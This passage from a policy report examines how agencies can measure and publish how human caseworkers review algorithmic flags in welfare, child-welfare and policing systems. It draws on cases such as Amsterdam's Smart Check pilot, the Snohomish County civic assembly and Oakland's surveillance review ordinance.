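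Reviewers should not see the group data while they decide, so the agency should store it separately. The time spent on each case is the least reliable of the six records. A file can stay open on a screen during lunch, and a caseworker may spend ten minutes on the phone about a case with the file closed. Averages over hundreds of cases can still show whether reviews take about two minutes or 20.

Regulators already expect some of this. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, tells organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including any challenge to the automated decision and what the reviewer considered. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a checklist on human intervention. It expects organisations to document oversight properly and to make it more formal where the risks are higher. The EDPS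 designed the checklist for institutions to assess themselves (EDPS, 2026).

### A worked example

A hypothetical benefits office receives 20,000 applications in a year. Its software flags 2,000 as probably ineligible, and ten reviewers take 200 of these each. They clear 200 people and refuse 1,800. Of those refused, 300 appeal and 120 win.

The office can use these figures to publish an override rate of 10% (200 of 2,000) and an appeal success rate of 40% (120 of 300). It doesn't know how many of the other 1,500 refusals, which nobody appealed, were wrong.

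To find out, the office draws 200 of those 1,500 files at random for a blind second review. The second readers see the application and the documents, but not the software's output or the first decision. The office mixes in some approved files so that the readers can't assume every file was a refusal. The readers conclude that 30 of the 200 people refused, or 15%, should have received the benefit.

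A different sample of 200 would have given a slightly different answer, and the true share is probably between 10% and 20%. Applying 15% to all 1,500 gives about 225 wrong refusals, with a range of 150 to 300.

| Wrongly flagged people | Number |
|---|---|
| Cleared by a case reviewer | 200 |
| Refused, then won on appeal | 120 |
| Refused and did not appeal (estimate) | 225 |
| Total | 545 |

If all the clearances were right, the case reviewers caught 200 of about 545 wrong flags, or 37%. Given the sample size, the figure could be between 32% and 43%.

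The override rate could not have shown this. It would also have been 10% if the software had made only 200 mistakes and the reviewers had caught every one. A 10% rate can be excellent or poor, depending on how many flags were wrong.

The appeal success rate is no better as a guide. Applying it to all 1,800 refusals would give an estimate of 720 wrong decisions, while assuming that everyone with a good case appeals would give 120. The estimate from the sample is 345. The rate can also fall when more wrong refusals are corrected. Suppose a local advice centre persuades another 300 people to appeal, and 15% of them win. Another 45 people get their money, but the success rate drops from 40% to 27.5%. Managers could present that drop as better decision-making, although the reviewers decided exactly as before.

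The 37% depends on the clearances being right. If 50 of the 200 people whom reviewers cleared were ineligible, the reviewers caught 150 of 495 wrong flags, or 30%. The second look can test this if it includes enough approved files. The second readers can also be wrong, so it's better to have two people read each file separately and discuss any disagreement. At 20 minutes a file, reading 200 files once takes about 67 hours, less than two weeks' work for one person.

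None of this covers the 18,000 applications that the software did not flag. If it should have flagged 1% of them, it missed 180, but a random sample of 200 would include only about two of those. To find more than a few, the office would need to sample thousands or have some other evidence of where to look. These misses cost money in a benefits office, but in a child welfare office they may be children in danger, and it would be reasonable to spend most of the checking budget there on finding them.

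Small groups raise a similar problem. If a group makes up a tenth of the sample, the second readers see 20 of its files and can expect to find three errors, too few to compare with other groups. The remedy is to sample small groups more heavily and then weight the results back to each group's true share. Yorke did this with her parliamentary questions, drawing 60 from most topics even though some made up less than 1% of the total.

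### Why rankings of reviewers mislead

With 200 files and an override rate of 10%, each reviewer in the example would clear about 20 people on average. Even if all ten were equally careful and received their files at random, only about 95% of their totals would fall between 12 and 28. There would be more than a one-in-four chance that at least one of them cleared 12 or fewer. A league table would put that reviewer at the bottom, though they may be no worse than a colleague who cleared 20.

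Better measures of quality are even less reliable for individuals. The blind sample contains about 20 files and three errors per reviewer, so a reviewer with no errors and one with six could be equally good. Reviewers may also handle different kinds of files. Someone who handles applications from self-employed people, whose income is hard to document, may see more wrong flags than a colleague and so should clear more flags.

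A total far outside the range, such as four clearances out of 200, is still worth following up because chance would almost never produce it. A supervisor or a panel should then read some of that reviewer's files, which may show a string of accepted flags with no sign that anyone opened the documents, or just a batch of easy cases. The forum should use the total only to choose which files to read, and rely on the files to explain it.

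The whole team's figures are much more solid, and the person who should answer for them is the manager who set the caseload.

### When a rate becomes a target

Suppose the managers in the example are embarrassed by the 37% and tell each reviewer to clear at least 10% of flags. A reviewer who has cleared 12 people by December needs eight more. The quickest way to find them is to pick the thinnest files, or the applicants who write the most persuasive letters. The override rate then rises whether or not the right people get their benefit. A target for fewer overrides would also do harm, because a reviewer could meet it by accepting every flag. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for changing it.

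Agencies can also make their figures look better without making better decisions. If the office concedes the 60 strongest appeals before they reach an appeal reviewer and leaves them out of the count, the share of appeals that succeed falls from 40% to 25% (60 of 240). Those 60 people benefit from the quick concession, but the first decisions are as bad as they were. Yorke's experiment shows the same effect. When she dropped the 291 hardest questions, those on which the eight versions of her classifier did not all agree, the accuracy of her default version rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its labels had changed.

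The blind sample is harder to manipulate because reviewers don't know which files the second readers will check. The agency could still choose lenient readers or exclude a type of case that tends to go wrong. Someone outside the programme's management should therefore draw the sample, and the published result should list any exclusions. Publishing the counts behind every percentage also helps, since anyone comparing two years would notice that 60 appeals had disappeared.

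### Publishing figures without exposing people

The office in the example could fit its annual report on reviewers on one page: the number of people at each stage, the result of the blind sample with its range, the typical time spent on a file, and any change to the software or its threshold during the year. It could break the main figures down by group, but small numbers can identify people. If a report shows that the only two applicants from one country in one district both lost their appeals, their neighbours may know who they are.

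To avoid identifying people through small counts, agencies usually withhold any count below a minimum, such as ten, or combine several years of data. Withholding one number is often not enough. If a report gives 300 appeals in total and the other groups' figures add up to 294, anyone can work out that the missing figure is six, so the agency also has to withhold a second figure or merge two groups.

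Reviewers' reasons are the most revealing record and the hardest to publish. The agency can publish categories, such as the number of overrides that depended on a document already in the file, and let a panel bound by confidentiality read the full reasons with names removed and reviewers identified by code. Publishing reviewers' names beside their decisions would expose them to the pressure that made elected judges harsher before an election. The UK already avoids this because its records list an accountable role rather than an individual, as Yorke notes.

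Secrecy rules offer little excuse for withholding these figures. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts that publishing some information could do harm, for instance by prejudicing law enforcement or helping people to game a process. The exact rule that triggers a fraud flag may well qualify, but it is hard to see how knowing that caseworkers cleared 200 flags last year would help a fraudster.

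### What the registers contain

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and many national ones followed.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers and Inventories* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, looking for 23 kinds of information. Every register included the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only two had a field for risks, and only two had one for outside evaluation. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals. It also had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but on average agencies had filled in only 55% of them.

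The finding on appeals is probably too harsh on the UK, because the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* has fields for appeals, the decisions people take and the training they need. But an agency can complete all of these with descriptions alone. For example, it can fill in the field on human decisions by writing that an official reviews each case, without reporting how often that official overrides the system's flags.

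The Dutch national register, launched in December 2022, is one of the largest, with 1,507 records in Das and Guha's data. Its entry for Smart Check, a tool Amsterdam tested in 2023 for selecting welfare applications to investigate, describes the human role better than most. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second officer investigated it, and a third official from another department made the final decision. The city wrote instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much and trained them to use its output.

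A claimant could learn from this entry that three people handled a flagged file, but not how many flags the first officer rejected, how much time officers had, or how many refusals applicants overturned. Counting the files at each of the three steps would have supplied the first figure with little extra work. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, about two years after the pilot ended. The entry's status is "out of use", but its text still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff, even though the city dropped the model after the pilot produced biased flags.

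Other Amsterdam entries give less information. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists a face-comparison tool, used when people register with the city, as an "impactful" algorithm in use, but its impact assessment field is empty. This doesn't prove that no assessment took place. Peljto and colleagues cite a recommendation that agencies should have to explain missing information, which would at least clarify whether one did.

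Helsinki's register names the officials responsible for supervising each system, so a resident knows whom to ask. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), the register's current entries include a parking and streets bot, a rental housing chatbot and a library assistant. These tools mostly answer questions, so there is no case reviewer whose conduct the register could describe. Critics cited by Peljto and colleagues argued in 2022 that the early Helsinki and Amsterdam registers covered uncontentious uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check addresses part of that criticism.

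UK central government has had to publish records of its algorithmic tools since February 2024, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that deal directly with the public. The government had published 59 records by May 2025, according to its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and Das and Guha counted 133 a year later. The records can describe in detail what an official sees. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, uses a tool that looks for urgent messages from claimants. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains that case managers see these messages highlighted in red and use the flag to decide what to read first. A claimant would also want to know how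 long an urgent message waits if the tool misses it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior official to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before a system goes into use, and to update it when the system changes. The questionnaire, available on the government wiki GCcollab, asks who developed and configured the system and whether the institution has assigned accountability for its design. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department, which makes them useful to visa applicants. Because the first assessment is written before launch, only the updates could report what officers did afterwards, and the questionnaire would have to ask for override figures.

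*Bureaucratic Silences* cites a study that found published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada. Some may not have needed one, since the directive exempts certain systems, such as those in testing. Canada's federal AI register, launched in November 2025, lists 409 systems but rarely describes how staff learn to interpret them. One entry covers a border agency tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data to rank matches and raise security flags on travellers. The register hardly mentions how officers treat those flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag is a hint that an officer may ignore or an order to search. Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that immigration lawyers complained about, does not appear under that name.

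Readers can't assume that a register is complete. Das and Guha could match only nine of the 168 Dutch records in an EU-wide inventory to entries in the Dutch register. Their matching was cautious and the two lists use different definitions, so the real overlap is probably larger. The public section of the EU's planned database of high-risk systems will omit those used for policing, migration and border control, which agencies will register in a closed section. People subject to these systems have few other ways to find out about them.

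Some evidence suggests that registers change what agencies do. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that registering a system made Dutch civil servants think about whether it was justified and what its legal basis was. She also found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and watchdog organisations found the information of limited use. She suggested writing entries for such organisations if the aim is outside accountability. This approach would suit reviewer statistics too, because few claimants will want to work through a sampling range but a legal advice centre might.

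### Who publishes results

Medicare Advantage insurers' appeal results are public, which shows that reversal rates can be published. Override rates are much harder to find, and none of the registers described here has a standard field for them.

DWP comes closest. It uses a model to flag requests that look fraudulent for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit. An employee then reviews each flagged request and decides. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment calls this decision the "ultimate safeguard". To measure the model's performance, DWP compares staff decisions on flagged requests with those on a random sample. By that measure, the model was about three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk in 2024/25, according to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

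This figure is accurate only if the reviewers' decisions are correct. Suppose staff reject 30% of flagged requests and 10% of the random ones, which makes the model look three times as good as random selection. If a third of the rejections among flagged requests happened only because staff trusted the flag, the true rate is 20% and the model is only twice as good. Reviewers who defer to the software would therefore raise its published score, because their wrongful refusals would be counted as correct flags.

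The fairness assessment also compares nationalities. The model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, and DWP compared this with the likelihood that a human then rejected the request, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP deserves credit for publishing the comparison. But equal rejection rates would show that the referrals were equally well founded only if staff had judged the files independently of the model. If they tended to accept its flags, the rates would be similar however bad the flags were.

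DWP seems to know how to solve this problem. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes what the legal campaign group learned about an algorithm that scores benefit claims for risk. Caseworkers do not see the score, and they receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. If that is accurate, their decisions are a fair test of the score, because they cannot defer to it. Foxglove, which had reason to find fault, said it could not prove that the algorithm decided any claim. The group spent three years getting this information, though DWP could have published it in two sentences in a public record.

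### Whether residents know

Publishing helps only if someone affected finds out. In spring 2021, Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues asked 1,566 residents about local government algorithms for *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023). The county had used its child welfare screening tool for more than four years by then, but only 8% of respondents had heard of any such algorithm, and another 25% were unsure. When they were shown a list, 52% recognised the smart traffic lights and 29% the predictive policing tool. The other tools were much less known, and 34% had heard of nothing on the list.

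The gap between 8% and 52% suggests that many people know about a tool without thinking of it as an algorithm. They may understand a notice better if it says "a computer program helped to choose your file for checking" than if it uses the word "algorithm".

Residents who had dealt with a local service were 2.8 times as likely to know of an algorithm as those who had not. Among people who knew of one, 48% had learned from the news and 24% from their own direct experience or that of a friend or relative. Non-white residents were more likely than white residents to know of an algorithm and to object strongly. Among all respondents, 37% approved of algorithms in social services, compared with 71% for transport.

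The respondents were volunteers from a university research registry, and fewer than one in five of those invited responded. People without an email address, who tended to be older, African American or less educated, could not take part. The researchers weighted the results to match the county's population, but people who join a research registry are probably better informed than their neighbours, so true awareness may have been even lower. The survey is five years old, and AI has been in the news a great deal since.

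The simplest way to reach affected people is through the decision letter. Helsinki published guidance in October 2026 that requires its services to disclose any use of AI that affects how they process a person's case. The office in the worked example could go further and print one result from its annual check in every refusal letter: "Last year we re-examined a sample of refusals that nobody had appealed, and 15 in every 100 were wrong." More people would appeal, and managers would have to find staff to hear them. At the office's error rate, about one in seven of those extra appeals would succeed even if people with strong cases were no more likely than others to appeal.

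## Advisory councils, assemblies and the choice of who speaks

The finding that 15 in every 100 refusals were wrong does little good until someone raises it with the agency's managers and can tell whether they have answered it. Agencies often give this job to an advisory body, whose advice they may ignore. Whoever sets up the body decides who sits on it and what it is asked, so an agency that makes both choices alone can usually get advice it finds acceptable.

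### Five ways to choose members

| How members join | What they know | Independence | Cost | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats for service users | How the agency treats people in practice | Their income or family may depend on the agency | Low, even with pay and travel | People the system passed over, and those too ill or busy to attend |
| Seats for organisations | The rules, and patterns across many cases | Weak where the agency funds the organisation | Low, since staff attend in working hours | People who belong to no organisation |
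| Open application | Varies, often one strong interest or grievance | Good, unless the agency picks among applicants | Low | People without free evenings |
| Random selection | Little at first, more after briefings | Strong, though the organiser picks the speakers who brief them | High | Small groups, which a draw can miss |
| Appointed experts | Law, statistics, how to read a bias test | Depends on who appoints and dismisses them | Low for volunteers, high for consultants | Usually the affected people |

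Nobody appears to have tested these methods against each other, so the table is a judgement from individual cases.

Open invitations attract people who already take part in politics. Mackey Guenther, who used to collect public feedback for the city of Edmonds, Washington, says in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* that older, retired homeowners tend to turn up and younger working families do not. A random draw helps with that, but when a system affects a small share of residents, the draw may pick few or none of them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. That is about 4% of the city's residents, so a random group of 29 residents would include about one recipient on average and would have about a 30% chance of including none.

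An agency could choose council members by lot from the people its system has decided about. It would write to a random sample of last year's claimants, some flagged and some not, and an outside body would draw the members from those who replied. The agency has to send the letters itself because its list of claimants is confidential. This method misses eligible people who never claimed, and in child welfare it misses children whose cases the office closed too soon. For them, the organisers would have to look elsewhere, for example among adults who were harmed as children after someone had reported their families.

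### Who was in the room in Allegheny County

Allegheny County says community engagement was a priority throughout the development of its child welfare screening tool. It cites six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena read eight documents on the tool, from 2014 to 2024, to see who those stakeholders were. The consultants who evaluated the project in 2018 listed the human services department's leaders, supervisors and caseworkers, along with service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by families the tool might score.

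The documents list participants by type, so a parent could have attended without being identified as one. But the county wanted to show that it had consulted widely, so it had good reason to mention any parent who took part.

Attendees at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, which is a reasonable question for a service provider. The presenters replied that it used only data the county already held. A parent who had been through an investigation might have asked why signs of poverty should raise a family's score. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that recorded this objection, even to reject it, although affected families had raised it with researchers in a 2019 study.

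Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* with 35 people, mostly child welfare workers and parents whom an agency had investigated. Most lived in New York or California, and they discussed risk-scoring tools in general, so their answers may not apply to Allegheny's tool. Of the 32 who answered a survey question on whether such tools would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, five agreed and eight were neutral.

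Much of what participants said concerned the agencies and their staff. Twenty-six participants did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. A mother said that after she called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and removed her child. Caseworkers worried that their managers would blame them if a child died after they had disregarded a high score. Several participants wanted agencies to use the data on families to evaluate caseworkers and services. A woman who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency said that six past cases on a family's record meant the system had failed to help six times.

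Some of this difference may come from the questions asked. The 2019 researchers worked with a child welfare agency and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton and colleagues worked independently and asked whether agencies should use the tools at all, which they think may explain why they heard new suggestions. The two studies also involved different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. The later sample leaned towards critics, since 13 participants came through an organisation for affected parents. It also included few people who had been in foster care or adopted, and so few who could speak for children whom an agency had failed to protect.

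Allegheny's caseworkers and supervisors attended the county's meetings as stakeholders whose opinions it wanted, and there is no sign that anyone asked them to justify a decision. At the early meetings they had none to justify, because the tool was not yet in use. In a 2022 study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the tool's scores alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. That might have surprised parents who distrust caseworkers' discretion, and they would have had reason to ask how the workers reduced the gap and whether all of them did.

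### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Unlike Allegheny, Amsterdam consulted the people its system would score. The city's Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and could advise the city on welfare whether or not officials asked. In late 2021, the team developing Smart Check presented its plans to the council.

Smart Check used 15 facts about a welfare applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, to estimate the risk of serious errors in the application. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Officials hoped that it would eventually replace the caseworkers who decided which applications to send to investigators. They had good reason to want fewer investigations, because more than half of investigations into new applications found nothing wrong, and investigators can check bank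 records and make unannounced home visits.

The council met the team three times and, in March 2022, advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city was using people's data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that the intrusion was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score 1,600 people to find about 48 frauds. The city could reply that it was also looking for serious mistakes, so there was more to find.

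The other bodies the city consulted, including its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all approved the project, and the city continued with it. In its first tests, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

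In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers assessed the same ones. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model flagged more people, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and it was no better than the caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

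The city gives a more favorable account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. It says that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is better supported. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters wrote their own tests, and that city officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The city's summary gives no figures. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

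Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

In response to the Participation Council's objections to particular variables, the developers dropped age and used fewer variables than planned. The council's main advice, to abandon the project, had no visible effect for 20 months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the project could continue because the adjusted model was fair, so good test results evidently counted for more than the council's opposition.

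By the time Groot Wassink acted, the pilot results had been disappointing and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher whom the city had asked to follow the project, had recommended stopping it. Groot Wassink told the city council that it would have been very difficult for him to justify a biased algorithm and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development. That is a fair description of how the model was changed, but if the pilot had found no bias, the advisory council's letter would almost certainly not have stopped Smart Check.

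Elected politicians had hardly more influence at the start. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to vote.

The Participation Council advised on the software but never questioned the caseworkers, whose decisions turned out to need scrutiny. While testing the model, the city also checked whom its caseworkers had flagged and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. By then the council had stopped engaging with the project, and it ceased to exist in 2024. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. Applicants went back to that process when the pilot ended. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but had postponed it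 several times by June 2025.

Welfare recipients in Rotterdam have been able to tell politicians about caseworkers. Kersing's *The Digital Welfare State* describes a city committee meeting in December 2021 about a "black book" of bad experiences with the benefits system, where five recipients spoke. One of them, Mrs Ceylan, said that officials came into people's homes in threes and turned everything upside down, even the laundry basket. She wanted the city to show people every file and note it held on them. The politicians could press the department for changes, but this would have become accountability in Bovens's sense if the caseworkers or their managers had been required to answer the speakers' questions.

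### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, chose its advisers by lot. In July 2025, the county council voted 3–1 to convene a civic assembly, which is similar to a jury but recommends policy, on the county's own use of AI (HeraldNet, *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, 2026).

Civic Genius, the non-profit programme that ran the assembly, sent letters to 15,000 random addresses and used software to draw a representative group from those who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The organisers planned for 40 members and still give that number, but reporters who followed the assembly counted 29. The organisers provided childcare, and members received $500 each, or about $12.50 an hour for the roughly 40 hours of work reported in the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks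 Like*. The payments for 29 people total $14,500, and the mailing, the venue and eight facilitators would have added to the cost.

The draw could balance the group by characteristics such as age, but everyone in it had answered an unsolicited letter and could spare three weekends. The draw still reached people a public hearing would have missed. The members included a trainee police officer, a retired engineer, a social worker and a middle school teacher, and many had never taken part in local government before.

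Experts in law, technology and government briefed the assembly, and small groups then studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate cameras and Cora, a program that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. Some members had hoped to keep AI out of county government and were dismayed to find so much of it in place. In role-playing exercises, one member had to report a heart attack to an automated operator that failed to recognise the emergency.

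Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that an assembly's recommendations needed 80% support to reach the county council, and 35 of more than 50 passed. The assembly wanted humans to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents when they were dealing with AI and give them legal recourse if it leaked their data. It also proposed a "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees.

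With 29 members voting, an 80% threshold requires 24 votes. This makes it hard for politicians to dismiss the results as the work of a faction, but it also lets six members block a proposal. Suppose three members had lost a benefit because of a computer error and wanted a rule to prevent it happening to others. They would have had to persuade 21 members who had never had that experience. A body with reserved seats for claimants would have started with more support for such a rule.

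The organisers also limited what the assembly could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, who works with schoolchildren, said that facilitators were dismissive when members raised the environmental cost of AI and steered them back to the subject. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had a specific question to answer for the county council. A group with three weekends needs limits, but the members could have had more say in the question if the organisers had set aside the first session for revising it.

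The county council decides what to do with the assembly's advice. Jared Mead, a council member who supported the project, expected to adopt as many of the recommendations as possible but probably not all, and said he would be disappointed if the council filed them away. The council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but it had apparently not turned any of the recommendations into law by early October. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a November event where Mead is due to speak, describes the recommendations without mentioning any that the county has adopted. Three months is a short time for a legislature, so a fair test would be whether the council has answered each of the 35 recommendations within a year, with reasons for those it rejects.

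The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* reports that FIDE North America, which advised on the assembly's design, will also evaluate the process. An evaluation of what the county did afterwards, by someone who had no part in the design, would be more useful.

The assembly considered tools and policies, but no 911 operator or caseworker had to explain a decision to it. Its members asked for humans to make all final decisions, which relies on such workers as a safeguard. That recommendation protects residents only if the workers have the time and authority to disagree with the software. The proposed oversight board could investigate whether they do, if the council creates the board and gives it access to staff.

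### A police ethics committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has taken advice on its data projects since 2019 from an ethics committee it shares with the region's elected police commissioner. The committee's members are appointed and include lawyers and academics. It publishes its papers and minutes, so outsiders can see what the force proposed and what the members thought of it.

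The committee's best-known refusal concerned Most Serious Violence, a system the force was helping to develop for police across England and Wales. It scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers had claimed that up to 75% of its predictions were accurate, but in 2020 they discovered a coding error in the training data, and the true figure was far lower. That August, Wired reported that the committee's experts had unanimously rejected the system. The police stopped developing it in that form and never used it in operations.

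This is a better result than the Participation Council achieved, but the case was also easier. The developers had found the error themselves and told the committee that the system could not do what they had promised. It is unclear whether the force would have accepted a refusal if the system had worked. The committee also published its papers, which brought the failure to public attention.

The committee reviews proposals and tools. Its members can ask the force how officers are supposed to use a risk score, but an officer who stops someone because of a score does not have to justify the stop to the committee. Anyone who wants the officer's reasons has to use the police complaints system or go to court.

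### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies, before they first use a high-risk system, to assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights. Each body must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the regulator of the results. The EU has delayed Article 27 along with other high-risk duties.

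Article 27 does not require the agency to speak to anyone it has identified as likely to suffer harm. Consultation appears only in the Act's preamble, where recital 96 says that agencies "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed that agencies should involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the final text left this out.

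When an organisation assesses the risks of processing personal data, Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The organisation initially decides whether this is appropriate, so it can often find a reason not to ask.

Amsterdam therefore did more for Smart Check than Article 27 would require of a city today. It could have written a complete assessment without the three meetings or the letter telling it to stop. The model would then have entered its pilot with more variables, possibly including age.

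Community groups can still use the article. When an agency has to describe its human oversight, they can ask how many minutes a caseworker has for each file and how often caseworkers override the system. The Act does not oblige the agency to answer a claimants' group, but a refusal would look odd from an agency that had just assured a regulator that its oversight worked.

### Whether advice can stop a project

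Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation can amount to what Arnstein called tokenism even when officials are sincere. Agencies record participation in forms they can count, such as meetings held and comments sorted by theme. These records have a category for requests to remove a variable, but none for objections to building the system at all. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted the community, and the consultation makes the project look more legitimate.

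The argument fits Amsterdam well, since the city acted on the advice about variables and later described the exercise as a success for participation. It fits less well in that the city also published the council's advice to stop. Pandey and Saxena studied only American documents, and documents can show how officials described a meeting but not whether they listened.

They also say that a well-designed consultation that produced real accountability to a community, without any outside legal power behind it, would prove them wrong, but they found no such case. The West Midlands refusal comes fairly close, because an advisory body said no and the project stopped. But the committee consists of appointed advisers, so the case does not show that the people the police would have scored could have got the same result.

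Supporters of advisory bodies reply that advice can stop a project without a veto, because it gives other people a reason to act. Stapleton and colleagues mention that parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm meant to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. Groot Wassink was thinking of what other parties would say about him. In both places, officials had to take account of opposition from outside the consultation, and an advisory body without outside allies will find it harder to get a project stopped. A body that publishes its advice, as the West Midlands committee does, at least gives potential allies something to use.

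A retrospective review of an advisory body can list each piece of its advice with the date, what the agency did next and the reason it gave. The list should separate advice to change a project from advice to abandon it. If an agency adopts nine of a council's ten suggested changes but never answers its request to drop the system, the council has improved the system but had no say in whether it should exist, and the agency should not claim the council's support.

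An agency can make advice count for more without giving up the final decision. It can promise to publish the advice in full and reply in writing before the system goes live. It can pay members for their time, which matters most for people who have the least time to spare. It can also agree in advance what result would end the project. Groot Wassink made it a condition that Smart Check should not discriminate, and he ended the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model met that condition. An advisory body without a veto should press for such a condition early, while officials are still confident that their system will pass.

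The body should ask for a similar condition for the case reviewers. Amsterdam had no such condition for its caseworkers, so evidence of bias led the city to stop using the model but leave the caseworkers' decisions as they were. If the city had agreed at the start to review the caseworkers' flags whenever it found a gap between groups, the Participation Council could have held it to that.

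## Community review that the law requires

Amsterdam's officials could set aside the Participation Council's letter because no law made them wait for its opinion. In some US cities, the police must submit a new surveillance tool to public review, and then to a vote by elected politicians, before they buy or use it. A review that the law requires before an agency may act is called a mandatory review. The agency cannot skip it even if it expects an unwelcome answer.

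By 2021, 25 US jurisdictions had passed some version of such a law, according to Pandey and Saxena. Civil liberties groups promote the model as Community Control Over Police Surveillance. It resembles Green's proposal that a democratically accountable body approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. The laws concern surveillance, so they cover only some automated decision systems. Oakland's version lists facial recognition, licence-plate readers and software that forecasts crime. It doesn't cover police case-management systems, and it probably wouldn't cover a fraud score in a benefits office.

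### The procedure in Oakland

The law in Oakland, California, grew out of a campaign against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port. The city set up a temporary committee to write privacy rules for the centre, then asked it for rules on the police's thermal cameras. The council adopted the camera rules in October 2015, and a city staff report cited the speed of that work as evidence that a standing body could be effective. The council created the Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016 and passed a surveillance ordinance in 2018. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the amended procedure.

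1. *Notice.* City staff must tell the commission's chair before they apply for a grant or invite proposals for new surveillance technology. The commission can then object before anyone has spent money.
2. *Two documents.* Staff write an impact report, which covers how the technology works, whether it could be discriminatory, what alternatives they considered and how it has performed elsewhere. They also write a use policy, which says who may use the technology and for what, how long the city keeps the data, and how the department will train users and check on them.
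3. *Public review.* The commission discusses both documents at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one.
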